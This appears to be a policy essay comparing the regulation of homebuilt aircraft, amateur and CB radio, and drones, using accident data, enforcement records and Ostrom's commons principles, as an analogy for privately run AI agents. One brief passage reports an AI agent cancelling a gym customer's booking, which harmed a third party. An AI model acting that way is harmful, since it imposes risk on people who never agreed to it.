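MOSAIC also helps people who buy a homebuilt second-hand. Previously, only a licensed mechanic, or the original builder with a repairman's certificate, could do the annual inspection. According to AVweb, any owner can now take a 16-hour course and, once certificated, inspect aircraft they own of the same general kind. Many mechanics are reluctant to work on homebuilts, so this should make inspections cheaper and easier to arrange. But a 16-hour course can't replace the knowledge the builder gained from making every part.

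Some owners need revised operating limitations before they can use the new privilege, and many are wary of asking because the FAA might add restrictions. EAA's *New Inspection Privileges for Amateur-Built Aircraft May Require New Operating Limitations* (2025) reports little fundamental difference, for most aircraft, between limitations from the late 1990s and those in use since 2024, which should reassure most of these owners.

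### The British alternative

Britain gives much more of the oversight to an association. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the national regulator, has authorised the Light Aircraft Association (LAA) to oversee most amateur-built aeroplanes. The LAA is a membership body funded largely by the people it supervises.

If the teacher lived in Kent, she would register her project with the LAA before or soon after starting. Its engineers would have to accept the design, and an LAA inspector would check the work at agreed stages, including before she closed up the wings. When she had finished, the LAA would authorise a set programme of test flights by a pilot it considered suitable. If the results were satisfactory, it would recommend that the CAA issue a permit to fly, the British counterpart of her American certificate. The LAA also handles the permit's yearly renewal and approves modifications.

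The British system catches mistakes earlier. An LAA inspector can see a badly glued joint while the builder can still repair it, whereas an FAA inspector may see only a photograph of it. The LAA's engineers also look at the design, which the FAA leaves entirely to the builder. But the British system gives builders less freedom. An American can build an unusual aircraft that no engineer has endorsed and fly it over empty country, while a British builder generally has to persuade the LAA first.

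Delegation also creates a conflict of interest, because an association might hesitate to disappoint the members whose fees it depends on. The CAA limits this danger by keeping the legal authority and auditing the LAA's work. The LAA also has a reason to be strict, because it could lose the delegation after a series of bad accidents.

Britain is more lenient with its smallest aircraft. Since 2014 it has exempted light single-seat microlights from airworthiness approval, though their pilots still need a licence. The United States requires neither for ultralights.

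### Who has accepted the risk?

The main argument for letting people fly aircraft that no engineer has approved is that they knowingly accept the risk. Adults are allowed to climb mountains and sail alone across oceans, and a person who has built an aeroplane understands its dangers better than most climbers understand theirs. Requiring full design approval would also end the hobby, because an amateur may build only one aircraft and cannot spread the cost over hundreds as a manufacturer can. The hobby has also produced useful ideas. Cirrus, now a leading maker of factory-built light aircraft, started by selling a kit.

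The argument is strongest when the builder flies alone and weaker when there are passengers. The teacher's friend may trust her despite the placard, without being able to judge her riveting, and a child can't give meaningful consent.

It can also be weak for a later owner, as in the case of the singer John Denver, who died in 1997 in a homebuilt aircraft he had just bought. Its builder had put the fuel selector, the valve for switching tanks, behind the pilot's left shoulder instead of following the designer's plans. US accident investigators concluded that Denver lost control while trying to reach it. They also blamed his failure to refuel and his lack of training in the aircraft. Denver knew the aircraft was a homebuilt, but he had not spent years learning its peculiarities, and no inspector had been required to reject the valve's position.

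People on the ground have not accepted the risk, and no placard can obtain their consent, so the rules try to keep the aircraft away from most of them. In Phase I, testing takes place over empty country or water. In Phase II, the limitations have usually allowed flight over towns only if the aircraft is high enough to reach a safe landing place after an engine failure, except during takeoff and landing.

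These rules expose fewer people to risk, but they don't solve the problem of consent. A farmer who lives beside a quiet airfield has no more agreed to the risk than someone in Chicago has, and the rules move it towards the farmer because fewer people live there. That can be defended as a way to reduce total harm, but not on the grounds that the farmer knowingly accepted the risk. Compensation could help. Britain requires aircraft owners to carry insurance for harm to third parties, but US federal law has no such general requirement for private owners.

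The same limit applies to privately run agents. Summer Yue could accept a risk to her own inbox, as a builder accepts the risk of a test flight. But the gym customer whose place Andrew Bird's agent cancelled was in the same position as the farmer, whatever Bird knew or had agreed to.

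## What did accident records show about homebuilt aircraft?

The rules for homebuilts are strictest in the first months of flying, on the assumption that an untested aircraft is the most dangerous kind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents independently of the FAA, compared that assumption with accident records in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). The study reports that homebuilts made up nearly 10% of the aircraft in general aviation (roughly all civil flying except airlines and charter companies) and flew about 4% of the hours. In 2011 they had about 15% of general aviation accidents and 21% of the fatal ones.

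The NTSB used three sets of evidence. It compared homebuilt accidents from 2001 to 2010 with those of similar factory-built aircraft. It then investigated all 224 homebuilt accidents of 2011, using an extra form to record who had built the aircraft, how they had tested it and how well the pilot knew it. Those accidents killed 67 of the 300 people on board. Accident files don't cover owners who haven't crashed, so EAA also surveyed owners and builders, and 4,923 responses were complete enough to use. The survey was voluntary and EAA promoted it to its own members, so it probably overrepresents keen and careful owners.

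### Rates, and the hours behind them

An aircraft that spends the year in a hangar can't crash, so a count of accidents means little until someone divides it by a count of flying. The NTSB's comparison group consisted mainly of single-engine piston aeroplanes on personal and business flights. These are its figures for 2010:

| Measure | Homebuilts | Comparable aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 |
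| Fatal accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 | 9.49 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 5.27 | 1.56 |

The gap is wider per hour than per aircraft because the average homebuilt flew less that year, about 42 hours compared with 58 for the comparison group. Over the whole decade, homebuilts had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per hour as that group, and about four times as many fatal ones.

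The published rate of 21.17 accidents per 100,000 hours is easy to reconstruct. The FAA estimated that 21,300 homebuilts were active in 2010 and that they flew about 0.9 million hours. At 9.07 accidents per 1,000 aircraft, they had about 193 accidents, or 21.4 per 100,000 hours, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

The hours are the least reliable part of this calculation because they come from an annual survey of owners. Kitplanes' *NTSB reviews homebuilt safety record* notes that private owners record and report their hours less accurately than commercial operators do, and that errors can badly distort the rate for such a small fleet. The rate would be about 18 if homebuilts flew 20% more than estimated and about 27 if they flew 20% less. To match the comparison group's rate of 9.49, they would have had to fly about 2 million hours, or 95 hours each instead of 42, and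 an error that large is unlikely. Homebuilts almost certainly crashed more often per hour, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to give to two decimal places.

The gap also almost disappears if the homebuilt rate includes aircraft that weren't flying. Nearly 33,000 homebuilts were registered, many of them inactive. Dividing the 193 homebuilt accidents by that total gives 5.8 per 1,000, close to the 5.54 for factory-built aircraft, but the factory-built rate counts only active aircraft.

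The NTSB had to correct even the number of accidents. Its database had a yes-or-no field for homebuilts, and investigators had often entered "yes" for other kinds of experimental aircraft. When NTSB staff checked the 2001–2010 records against FAA certification papers, they removed 324 aircraft from the homebuilt count and added 46. The net reduction of 278 was more than a tenth of the total. Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study* judged the NTSB's method sound, which carries some weight because the magazine's readers are homebuilders.

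### New aircraft and new owners

Homebuilts are especially dangerous during two periods, which overall accident rates don't show. One is an aircraft's first few hours of flight. Among aircraft that had accidents from 2001 to 2010 and whose flight hours were known, 9% of the homebuilts had flown for less than ten hours, compared with 0.3% of the factory-built aircraft.

Nobody recorded what share of homebuilt flying took place in an aircraft's first ten hours, but it can be roughly estimated. If 1,000 new homebuilts entered service each year, about twice the fleet's net growth, their first ten hours would add up to 10,000 hours a year. That is about 1% of all homebuilt flying, but 9% of the accidents happened in those hours.

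In 2011, 34 of the accident aircraft were still in Phase I, and ten accidents happened on an aircraft's first flight, nine of them with the builder flying. The pilots in the Phase I accidents had a median of 1,000 hours of flying experience but only four hours in that type of aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012), its letter to the FAA about the study.

The danger rises again when somebody else buys the aircraft. Fourteen of the 2011 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used homebuilt, and five were fatal. Even if 3,000 homebuilts, about one in seven of the active fleet, had changed hands that year, there would have been one accident for every 214 of these first flights. Homebuilts as a whole had about one accident for every 4,700 hours. Earlier records could not have revealed this pattern because they did not reliably show whether the pilot had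 built or bought the aircraft.

One of the 14 accidents happened in Heath, Ohio, in August 2011. The pilot had bought a Lancair 235 from its builder almost a year earlier and had reportedly not flown it since. A witness saw the aeroplane roll from side to side just above the runway, clear a row of hangars by about ten feet and dive into trees. The pilot died. The aeroplane had flown 1,131 hours, well past its test period, but those tests had not prepared its new owner to fly it. Someone who installs an agent configured by a stranger similarly lacks the experience that went into its settings.

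In the study, 55% of the accident aircraft had been bought used, but only about 24% of the owners who answered the survey had bought theirs used. However, builders may have been more willing to answer a homebuilders' survey, and nobody knew how many hours each group flew. The NTSB concluded that it could not tell whether buyers faced a higher risk than builders overall.

### Engines and loss of control

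Structural failure caused only one of the 224 homebuilt aircraft accidents in 2011, according to *NTSB issues amateur-built aircraft safety recommendations*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA.

Engine trouble and loss of control in flight each accounted for about 23% of homebuilt accidents from 2001 to 2010, against about 14% in comparable aircraft. Loss of control often begins when a pilot flies too slowly and the wings stop producing enough lift. It accounted for 44% of fatal homebuilt accidents, against 30% of fatal accidents in comparable aircraft. Walsh (2026) reports in *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* that loss of control caused 44% of deaths in all general aviation aeroplanes from 2016 to 2025.

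Many of the engine failures had simple causes, such as a badly fitted coolant hose, loose spark plugs or an oil line that had rubbed against a clamp. In April 2011 an RV-10 with about four hours of flying caught fire over Ohio because a fuel-line fitting was loose. The pilot put out the fire and landed in a pasture. Converted car engines powered 15% of the aircraft in that year's accidents but accounted for 23% of the engine failures, which supports the FAA's decision to require longer testing for them.

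Homebuilt pilots who had accidents between 2001 and 2010 had flown more in total than pilots in the comparison group (a median of 1,000 hours, compared with 810), so a lack of general flying experience doesn't explain the loss-of-control accidents. But the homebuilt pilots had spent only 61 hours in the type of aircraft they crashed, compared with 152 for the other group.

The NTSB therefore recommended transition training, which prepares a pilot for an unfamiliar type of aircraft. It noted that 58% of builders in the survey had taken some, while investigators found evidence of a training requirement for only 8% of accident pilots. These figures aren't directly comparable, because pilots can take training that nobody requires. It is fairer to compare requirements in both groups. Insurers had required training for about a third of the builders in the survey, while only 9 of the 102 builders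 in the accident group reported any requirement. The gap is still large, although investigators could not interview the pilots who had died.

### The Australian study

Australian investigators reached similar conclusions using a different accident database and different estimates of flying hours. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013) covers accidents from 1988 to 2010. Amateur-built aeroplanes had three times the accident rate of comparable factory-built ones, and more than five times the rate of accidents causing death or serious injury.

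Their pilots also had more experience overall but less in the type they were flying. Structural failures were again uncommon. Mechanical trouble, mainly engine failure, started more than half of the accidents, a larger share than in the United States, though the two agencies classified causes differently. Mechanical failures remained unusually common after the test period, so Australian builders had not found all the faults during testing.

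The agreement makes it unlikely that a flaw in the American hours survey produced the main result. The check isn't fully independent, because Australia modelled its current rules for experimental aircraft on the American ones in 1998. The check also leaves out a separate recreational scheme that had about three times as many amateur-built aircraft as the main register.

### What happened to the 16 recommendations

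The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. FAA policy requires a written reply within 90 days, and a recommendation stays active until the NTSB closes it. Twelve of the study's recommendations went to the FAA and four to EAA. EAA's president, Rod Hightower, called some of the recommendations to the FAA "worrisome" and argued that education would work better than regulation, according to AVweb's *EAA Responds To NTSB Report*.

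| Subject | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A second pilot on test flights | FAA (1) | The FAA allowed it in 2014 |
| A fuel-system test before certification | FAA (1) | Not compulsory, but EAA asks members to pledge to follow good practice |
| FAA acceptance of the test plan, and later of the results and flight manual | FAA (2) | Not compulsory, but since 2023 builders can choose a task-based programme that produces a handbook |
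| Training in flight testing | FAA (1), EAA (1) | EAA published a test manual and offered online seminars |
| Electronic recordings of test flights | FAA (2), EAA (1) | EAA was working with three instrument makers in 2018 |
| Paid instruction in experimental aircraft | FAA (1), EAA (1) | EAA listed the approved instructors by 2013, and was still asking for a better FAA policy in 2018 |
| A coalition to promote transition training | FAA (1), EAA (1) | EAA set one up, with 38 member organisations by 2018 |
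| A review when a used homebuilt changes hands, and a return to Phase I where necessary | FAA (2) | Registering a used homebuilt still requires no such review |
| The kit or design of each homebuilt in the registry | FAA (1) | The public registry file now has fields for the kit's maker and model |

EAA's account of this comes mostly from a progress letter described in EAA (2018). The NTSB was satisfied with the work, and its chairman said that EAA's actions on test training "exceed the intent" of the recommendation (quoted in EAA, 2019).

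The recommendations that relied on voluntary effort were the most successful. The proposals to have an official check a builder's tests did not become requirements, so Phase I flight testing still ends when the builder certifies that it is complete. Buyers of used homebuilts gained the least, because their main new protection is optional training.

Some of the proposals were also old. The NTSB had already complained about the registry, and about pilots flying unfamiliar homebuilts with too little training, in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997). It closed the registry recommendation as acceptably resolved in 1998, but in 2012 a builder could still register a well-known kit under an invented name such as "John Doe Model 1", which made it hard to warn everyone who owned that design about a fault. The NTSB made further training recommendations after John Denver's fatal crash, closed them by 2001,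 and raised the subject again in 2012.

### Fatal accidents since 2012

Fatal homebuilt accidents fell from 54 in 2011 to 29 in the year to September 2025, according to EAA (2026), but the decline was uneven. Counting by federal fiscal year, which ends in September, there were 50 in 2012 and 35 in 2013, according to AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013*. AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* gives 51 for 2014 and 40 for 2015. The total was about 30 by 2017 and 29 in 2024.

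When there are about 40 fatal accidents a year, chance alone will often move the total by six or more in either direction. The drop in 2013 and the rebound a year later were therefore weak evidence that safety had changed. The size of the long-term decline also depends on the starting year. EAA's *Experimental category aircraft safety record at all-time best* (2024) reports a 25% fall over a decade and attributes part of it to safety programmes. The fall is 43% if measured from 2014 and 17% if measured from 2013.

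These totals are also counts, not rates. The FAA sets a yearly ceiling for fatal accidents in all experimental aircraft at 1% below the average of the previous three years, according to EAA's *Accident Numbers Round-Off Fiscal Year Well Under FAA Limit* (2017). Owners could meet that ceiling just by flying less. EAA says flying hours have increased, which would make the improvement larger than the counts show, but this claim depends on the same kind of estimate as before. In 2025 experimental aircraft had 42 fatal accidents, one below the ceiling but five more than the year before.

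The study accounts for only a modest part of the decline, because the rest of general aviation also became safer. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Winter 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a joint government and industry safety committee, puts the overall fatal accident rate for 2025 at 0.61 per 100,000 hours, a record low. AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026) counts 164 fatal general aviation accidents in 2024. Homebuilts had 29 fatal accidents in nearly the same period, about 18% of that total, compared with 21% in 2011. If the study had caused most of the improvement, the homebuilt share should have fallen much further.

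The second-pilot programme probably helped, since it addressed a danger the NTSB had documented. But the FAA never made the most demanding recommendations compulsory, so the record can't show how well they would have worked.

### What the records depend on

Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, so the NTSB doesn't have to rely on news coverage to learn of crashes. By 2012 its database held about 70,000 cases.

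The NTSB is independent of the FAA and doesn't write the flying rules or issue licences, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own decisions. The law also keeps its accident reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives the people involved somewhat less reason to hide their mistakes.

Investigators can use wreckage to check what those people tell them, or to work out what happened if the pilot died. For example, a fuel fitting that was loose before a crash may still be loose afterward. But in many of the 2011 engine failures, investigators could not find out why the engine had lost power.

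The aircraft registry linked each accident to a certification file, except those involving two unregistered aircraft. The NTSB also used the registry's addresses to send owners 22,000 postcards about the survey. The FAA's estimate of flying hours was the least reliable part of the evidence, but the NTSB needed it to calculate risk per hour.

### NASA's reports of near misses

Accident investigators mostly study flights that ended badly, although a near miss can reveal the same danger earlier. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

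The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller fills in a form describing what happened, with contact details in a separate section. NASA's analysts can call the person with questions. They then return the contact section, stamped with the date as proof of the report, and keep only an anonymous version. They alert the FAA or a manufacturer to urgent hazards and add many reports to a public database.

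FAA rules bar the agency from using the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it will still normally waive a fine or suspension for anyone who reported it within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

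This protection encourages people to report mistakes that nobody else would discover. It also makes the number of reports a poor measure of danger, since some pilots file mainly to protect themselves and many others never file. If reports of a confusing fuel valve double in a year, more pilots may be turning it the wrong way, or more may have heard about the waiver.

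## When have hobby clubs kept order, and when have they failed?

Hobby clubs depend on members to notice and act on each other's mistakes, whereas NASA's reporting system depends on pilots to describe their own. The clubs' approach has had very uneven results. Radio amateurs have policed one another since at least the 1930s, and homebuilders have long advised each other before first flights. Hardly anyone kept order on Citizens Band radio in the 1970s. When cheap camera drones went on sale in the 2010s, model-aircraft clubs had decades of experience with voluntary rules, but most new owners never joined a club.

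### Why radio's volunteer observers lost heart

According to ARRL, amateurs known as Official Observers helped the FCC keep order on the bands for more than 85 years. They listened for violations and wrote to the people responsible, and they sent notes of thanks to people who operated well. If someone ignored the letter, an observer could do little except collect evidence and hope the FCC would act on it.

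In March 2017 there were 744 observers, but only about a quarter had been filing their monthly reports. Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues (2018), in *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, attributed this to poor morale after the FCC failed to follow up on cases. The FCC had closed field offices and cut its field staff. Observers also sent notices under their own names, and some feared retaliation, which had occasionally happened.

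ARRL had an interest in blaming the FCC, since it had been pressing for more enforcement. But the committee also blamed ARRL. The employee who ran the programme had left, someone with other duties had taken over, and many observers then heard little or nothing from headquarters. Some had probably just stopped taking part over time, given that 155 of the 744 had been appointed before 2000.

In 2019 the FCC and ARRL signed an agreement that replaced the observers with Volunteer Monitors. ARRL ended every observer's appointment and invited them to apply again. Applicants had to have held a licence for at least three years, have a clean record with the FCC, pass an interview and complete training. ARRL (2024) limits the programme to 250 monitors, with no more than five in each of its regional sections, and accredits them for up to three years at a time.

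The new programme has about a third as many volunteers as the old one, but the FCC promised to give their cases priority. Hollingsworth and colleagues recommended that monitors remain anonymous, have no contact with suspects and send their evidence to headquarters, which would write any letters. They also wanted monitors to record repeated violations so that the FCC could use documented patterns to direct its few remaining field staff.

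### From a friendly letter to a lost licence

The mildest letter is a commendation, such as the one ARRL sent in August 2021 to an operator in Roseville, California, for exemplary conduct during an on-air meeting (ARRL, *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report*, 2021).

The next step is an advisory notice, an attempt to settle a violation informally before the FCC gets involved. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) counts 11 notices in a month when monitors listened for 4,439 hours, or about one for every 400 hours. At least five went to people who had used frequencies their licence class didn't cover. ARRL's *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) counts ten more notices that month.

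Many of these violations look like carelessness. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) reports that 21 operators in 14 states received advisories after a contest in March 2021 because their signals had spilled over the lower edge of the 40-metre voice band while they were calling the same two stations. All of them should have known where the band ended. The exam had not prevented the mistake, but a letter might well keep them from repeating it.

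Some advisories carry a threat. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) covers notices to operators in 11 places. One notice went to a man in Los Angeles who kept using a repeater after its owner had told him to stop. It informed him that the FCC had been asked not to renew his licence until he resolved the case. An operator in Powell, Wyoming, who had been sending distorted digital signals, corrected the fault.

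If advice doesn't work, ARRL can send a final notice and refer the case to the FCC. It did this in August 2021 with a licensee in New Caney, Texas, who faced losing either his licence or his right to transmit by voice. The monitors also refer cases that a friendly letter is unlikely to fix. ARRL's *June 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Activity Report Released* (2021) describes two referrals, one of them involving a taxi company in Alaska operating on an amateur band.

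Only the FCC can impose a penalty. It can issue a formal notice of violation, propose and confirm a fine, or refuse to renew a licence. A threat to the licence sometimes works without a hearing. In 2021 the FCC told an applicant in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, that it would review the monitors' complaints before deciding whether to renew his licence. He withdrew his application and lost his right to transmit.

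The monthly reports are better evidence of effort than of results. In October 2021 monitors listened for 6,221 hours, then a record, or about 25 hours each if all 250 places were filled. But ARRL rarely reports whether people who received notices changed their behaviour, and nobody measures how many violations the monitors miss. The programme also depends heavily on Riley Hollingsworth, who once ran amateur enforcement at the FCC. He chaired the committee that designed the programme and now administers it, and ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* directs the public to email complaints to him. By mid-2026 all the places were full, but ARRL had posted only January's summary for the year.

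### Two men who would not stop

When persuasion fails, the FCC can step in. In 2015, its agents four times traced music on 3.908 MHz to the home of Philip Beaudet, a licensed amateur in Burney, California, and the FCC sent him a notice of violation the next year, according to ARRL's *FCC Notice of Violation Alleges Malicious Interference, Transmitting Music, Failure to Identify* (2016).

After more complaints, an agent from the San Francisco office drove to Burney three times in ten days in November and December 2022. Each evening he located the signal and heard Beaudet playing recordings over a group's regular on-air meeting without giving his call sign. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) proposed a penalty of $24,000, with each of the three days adding $7,000 for interference and $1,000 for failure to identify himself. Beaudet had 30 days to pay or contest it.

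Nearly eight years had passed since agents first traced a signal to the same house. Other amateurs on the band knew who the operator was and where he lived, but that made no difference until the FCC sent an agent to Burney. The FCC based its case on amateurs' complaints and its agent's observations, without citing the Volunteer Monitors, so the case is better evidence about the limits of peer pressure than about the monitoring programme.

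William Crowell, another Californian, held out for longer. He could legally transmit for about 12 years after his licence expired in 2007, because the rules allowed him to continue while his renewal was pending. The FCC referred the renewal to a judge because of allegations that he had jammed other stations and used indecent language, and the case then stopped for several years while Crowell tried to have the judge removed. In 2016 the FCC fined him $25,000. The judge dismissed the renewal in 2018 because Crowell refused to attend a hearing in Washington, and the FCC rejected his appeal in February 2020, according to ARRL's *FCC Turns Down Amateur Licensee’s Appeal* (2020).

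The FCC can impose larger penalties when public safety is at stake. It fined an amateur $34,000 for interfering with a Forest Service frequency (FCC, 2024), though that case did not come from the volunteers. But for ordinary nuisance on the amateur bands, the last steps of enforcement are so slow that a stubborn person can ignore them for years. Amateur radio copes because very few amateurs are that stubborn.

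### Advisers for aircraft builders

Volunteers from EAA, the homebuilders' association, help people who ask, but EAA does not monitor its members or send warnings. *Experimental-Amateur Built Aircraft Safety*, an EAA presentation from about 2013, describes two kinds of volunteer. Technical counselors work one to one with builders on the quality of the aircraft. Flight advisors help test pilots, new owners and people considering building or buying an aircraft prepare to fly safely.

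A technical counselor might visit a garage before the builder closes up a wing and point out a fuel line that will rub against a bracket. A flight advisor might ask the builder how much she has flown recently and suggest that a more experienced pilot make the first flight. Neither has any authority over the aircraft, so she can ignore their advice and fly anyway.

These volunteers concentrate on dangers that the NTSB documented, such as loose fittings, first flights and new owners, but it is unclear whether their advice reduces accidents. EAA's presentation gives no accident rates for builders who did or did not use an adviser, and comparing those rates could mislead anyway, because careful builders may be more likely to seek advice. Suppose careful builders have a 1% chance of an accident during testing, careless ones have a 3% chance, and advice changes nothing. If 80% of the people who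 consult an adviser are careful, but only 20% of those who don't, the accident rates will be 1.4% and 2.6% respectively, and advisers will seem to have nearly halved the risk.

A fairer test would compare similar builders who differ mainly in how far they live from the nearest counselor. An easier one would collect the counselors' notes and count the serious faults they found that builders then repaired. That count would show whether the visits catch the kinds of fault that cause crashes, though it would not give an accident rate.

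The national record is also hard to interpret. EAA called both programmes "longstanding" in 2013, so they were probably available for much of the decade that the NTSB studied. Homebuilts were still less safe than factory-built aircraft, although the gap might have been wider without the programmes. EAA presents them as ways of improving safety without new regulation, which gives it a reason to judge them favourably. However skilled the advisers are, the most reckless builders are the least likely to ask them for help.

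### Citizens Band in the 1970s

Citizens Band (CB) was a short-range radio service, near 27 MHz, that the general public could use without taking an exam. A station licence cost $4 from March 1975, according to AMECO's *CB Rules & Regulations* (1976). Truck drivers took up CB after the 1973 oil crisis to find fuel and warn each other about speed traps, and other drivers soon copied them.

According to AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977), annual sales of CB sets passed one million in 1973 and then at least doubled in each of the next three years. By 1977 an estimated 20 million sets were in use, about 27 times the number of amateur radio licences in April 2026. Nearly all CB users had arrived within four years.

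Many CB users never applied for a licence. Users went by nicknames instead of their call signs, so listeners usually couldn't tell who was speaking. Some fitted illegal amplifiers. The rules also suited users badly. Two stations could talk for no more than five minutes before falling silent for at least one. They were supposed to avoid "lengthy or meaningless discussions", but many people had bought CB sets to chat.

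The FCC had neither the staff nor the legal powers to deal with this. Congress's audit office, GAO (1975), reviewed enforcement and found problems that included routinely reduced fines, danger to FCC staff, and unequal penalties for licensed and unlicensed violators. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, explained the unequal penalties in a speech the following year. The FCC could not fine unlicensed users, so they were harder to punish than users who had paid $4 for a licence. It had to ask the Justice Department to take their cases instead, and Quello (1976) called the result "a lower level of enforcement than is desirable".

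The Justice Department was not eager to enforce the citizens band (CB) radio rules either. The Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020) summarises a memo in which the department's lawyers told the Attorney General that the rules were "virtually unenforceable". Courts could order violators to stop, but CB radios were easy to buy and violations were widespread.

CB did have clubs, including REACT, a national network of volunteers who listened to the emergency channel and relayed calls for help. Truckers also customarily met on channel 19. These arrangements worked because everybody gained by following them. A driver who wanted to hear about speed traps, for example, had to be on the channel where others reported them. People who gained from running illegal amplifiers had no such reason to cooperate, and the clubs could not find or exclude them.

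By May 1976 the government was already considering alternatives to licensing CB users, which appear on a list of discussion topics from that month in *Citizen Band Radio*, a file of White House papers. Congress gave the FCC power to fine unlicensed users in 1978, but by then there were millions of them. In 1982 Congress let the FCC drop individual CB licences, and the FCC did so in 1983. Anyone may now use CB without applying for a licence, though limits on power and equipment remain.

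A 1982 law allowed the FCC to use volunteers to watch for violations on both the amateur bands and CB, but only the amateurs built a lasting programme. They already had an association, call signs and members with something to lose, while CB by then had none of these on a useful scale.

Ending the CB licence meant the rules had failed, but the public suffered little harm. A legal CB set transmits with only a few watts, so most of the harm fell on other CB users and on neighbours whose televisions picked up interference. A regulator could not have responded to disorder among aircraft by ending licensing.

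### Model aircraft, and then drones

For most of the twentieth century, anyone who wanted to fly a radio-controlled aeroplane in the United States needed a place to take off and usually a teacher, and both were easiest to find at a club. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), founded in 1936, wrote a safety code and insured its members against liability. A member who flew recklessly could lose the use of the field, which was a real penalty for someone with a large model and no other runway.

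The FAA mostly left the clubs alone. From 1981 to 2014, its role in the hobby consisted of a single document of recommendations, according to Popular Science's *A Big Fight Over Little Airplanes*. In 2012, Congress barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a national club's safety guidelines.

Hobbyists did not need a club to fly quadcopters, which take off vertically and steady themselves. A beginner could buy one in a shop and fly it from a car park the same afternoon. Membership of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) grew from about 145,000 in 2008 to 188,000 in 2015, but Americans bought an estimated one million drones between 2013 and 2015. AMA tried to reach the new owners by persuading 58 manufacturers and distributors to put safety leaflets in the box. However, it could not enforce the rules on people who flew in parks and back gardens,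 because they did not use a club field from which they could be banned.

From December 2015, hobbyists had to register, pay $5 and mark their registration number on any aircraft above 250 grams. AMA objected, with some justification, that the rule also covered ordinary model aeroplanes, whose owners had caused little trouble for decades. John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the rule in court, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court ruled that the 2012 law prohibited such rules. Congress restored registration that December, and in 2018 it replaced the hobbyists' exemption with a set of conditions.

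One condition is a knowledge test, which the FAA introduced in 2021. The test is free, online and almost impossible to fail, because the site explains each wrong answer and lets the user correct it before issuing the certificate. It therefore works as a short lesson, and anyone willing to spend half an hour on it can pass. The test providers keep no record of who has passed.

The FAA also requires drones to broadcast an identification code, their position, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Full enforcement began in March 2024. A bystander can read the code with a phone app, but only the authorities can match it to a name. Clubs and schools can apply for fixed sites where people may fly without broadcasting, which gives hobbyists a reason to fly at a club.

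### How many drone owners comply?

In the first month of registration, 300,000 owners signed up, far more than the AMA had members. By the May 2017 court ruling, the FAA had registered more than 800,000 hobbyists, even though few police officers were checking for compliance. Recreational registrations had fallen to about 400,000 by 2024.

That fall could have several innocent explanations. Registrations expire after three years, and many drones go unused after the first summer. Manufacturers also began selling 249-gram models, which hobbyists don't have to register. These totals can't be turned into a compliance rate because nobody knows how many people still fly drones heavy enough to need registration. If the million drones sold from 2013 to 2015 belonged to 700,000 people, the first month's registrations would have covered at most about 43% of them, and somewhat less if many registrants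 flew only model aeroplanes.

Reports from aircraft pilots suggest that many drone owners ignore the rules on where to fly. The FAA logged 238 drone sightings in all of 2014, and in recent years it has received more than 100 a month near airports. These reports are also a poor measure of how often owners break the rules, because a pilot passing at 150 knots can mistake a balloon for a drone, and the number of drones has grown. AMA examined 764 early reports and found that pilots had described only 27 as near misses, although AMA was fighting the registration rule at the time.

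Drones now broadcast something like a call sign, which should make offenders easier to find, but only if somebody is listening. In 2024 Congress's auditors interviewed state and local police and found that they knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. Drones also lack an equivalent of amateur radio's hundreds of thousands of hobbyists, who would notice a missing call sign.

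### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked why some groups share a resource for centuries while others ruin it. She compared long-lasting arrangements, such as those for Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation canals, with others that had failed or were fragile, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these conditions overall.

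| Ostrom's condition | Amateur radio | Homebuilt aircraft | Citizens Band | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes, through the exam and call sign | Yes, through registration and pilot certificates | Only on paper | Weak until registration, and partial since |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Mostly | Yes, since limitations attach to each aircraft | No, the rules discouraged ordinary chat | Mixed |
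| Users can help change the rules | Yes, through ARRL and public comments | Yes, through EAA | Very little | Club members can, but most owners don't take part |
| Users, or people answerable to them, watch for violations | Yes | Partly, since advisers see only those who ask | Hardly at all | Only at club fields |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Yes, though the last steps are slow | The FAA has them, advisers don't | Mainly for licensed users | Clubs have them for members |
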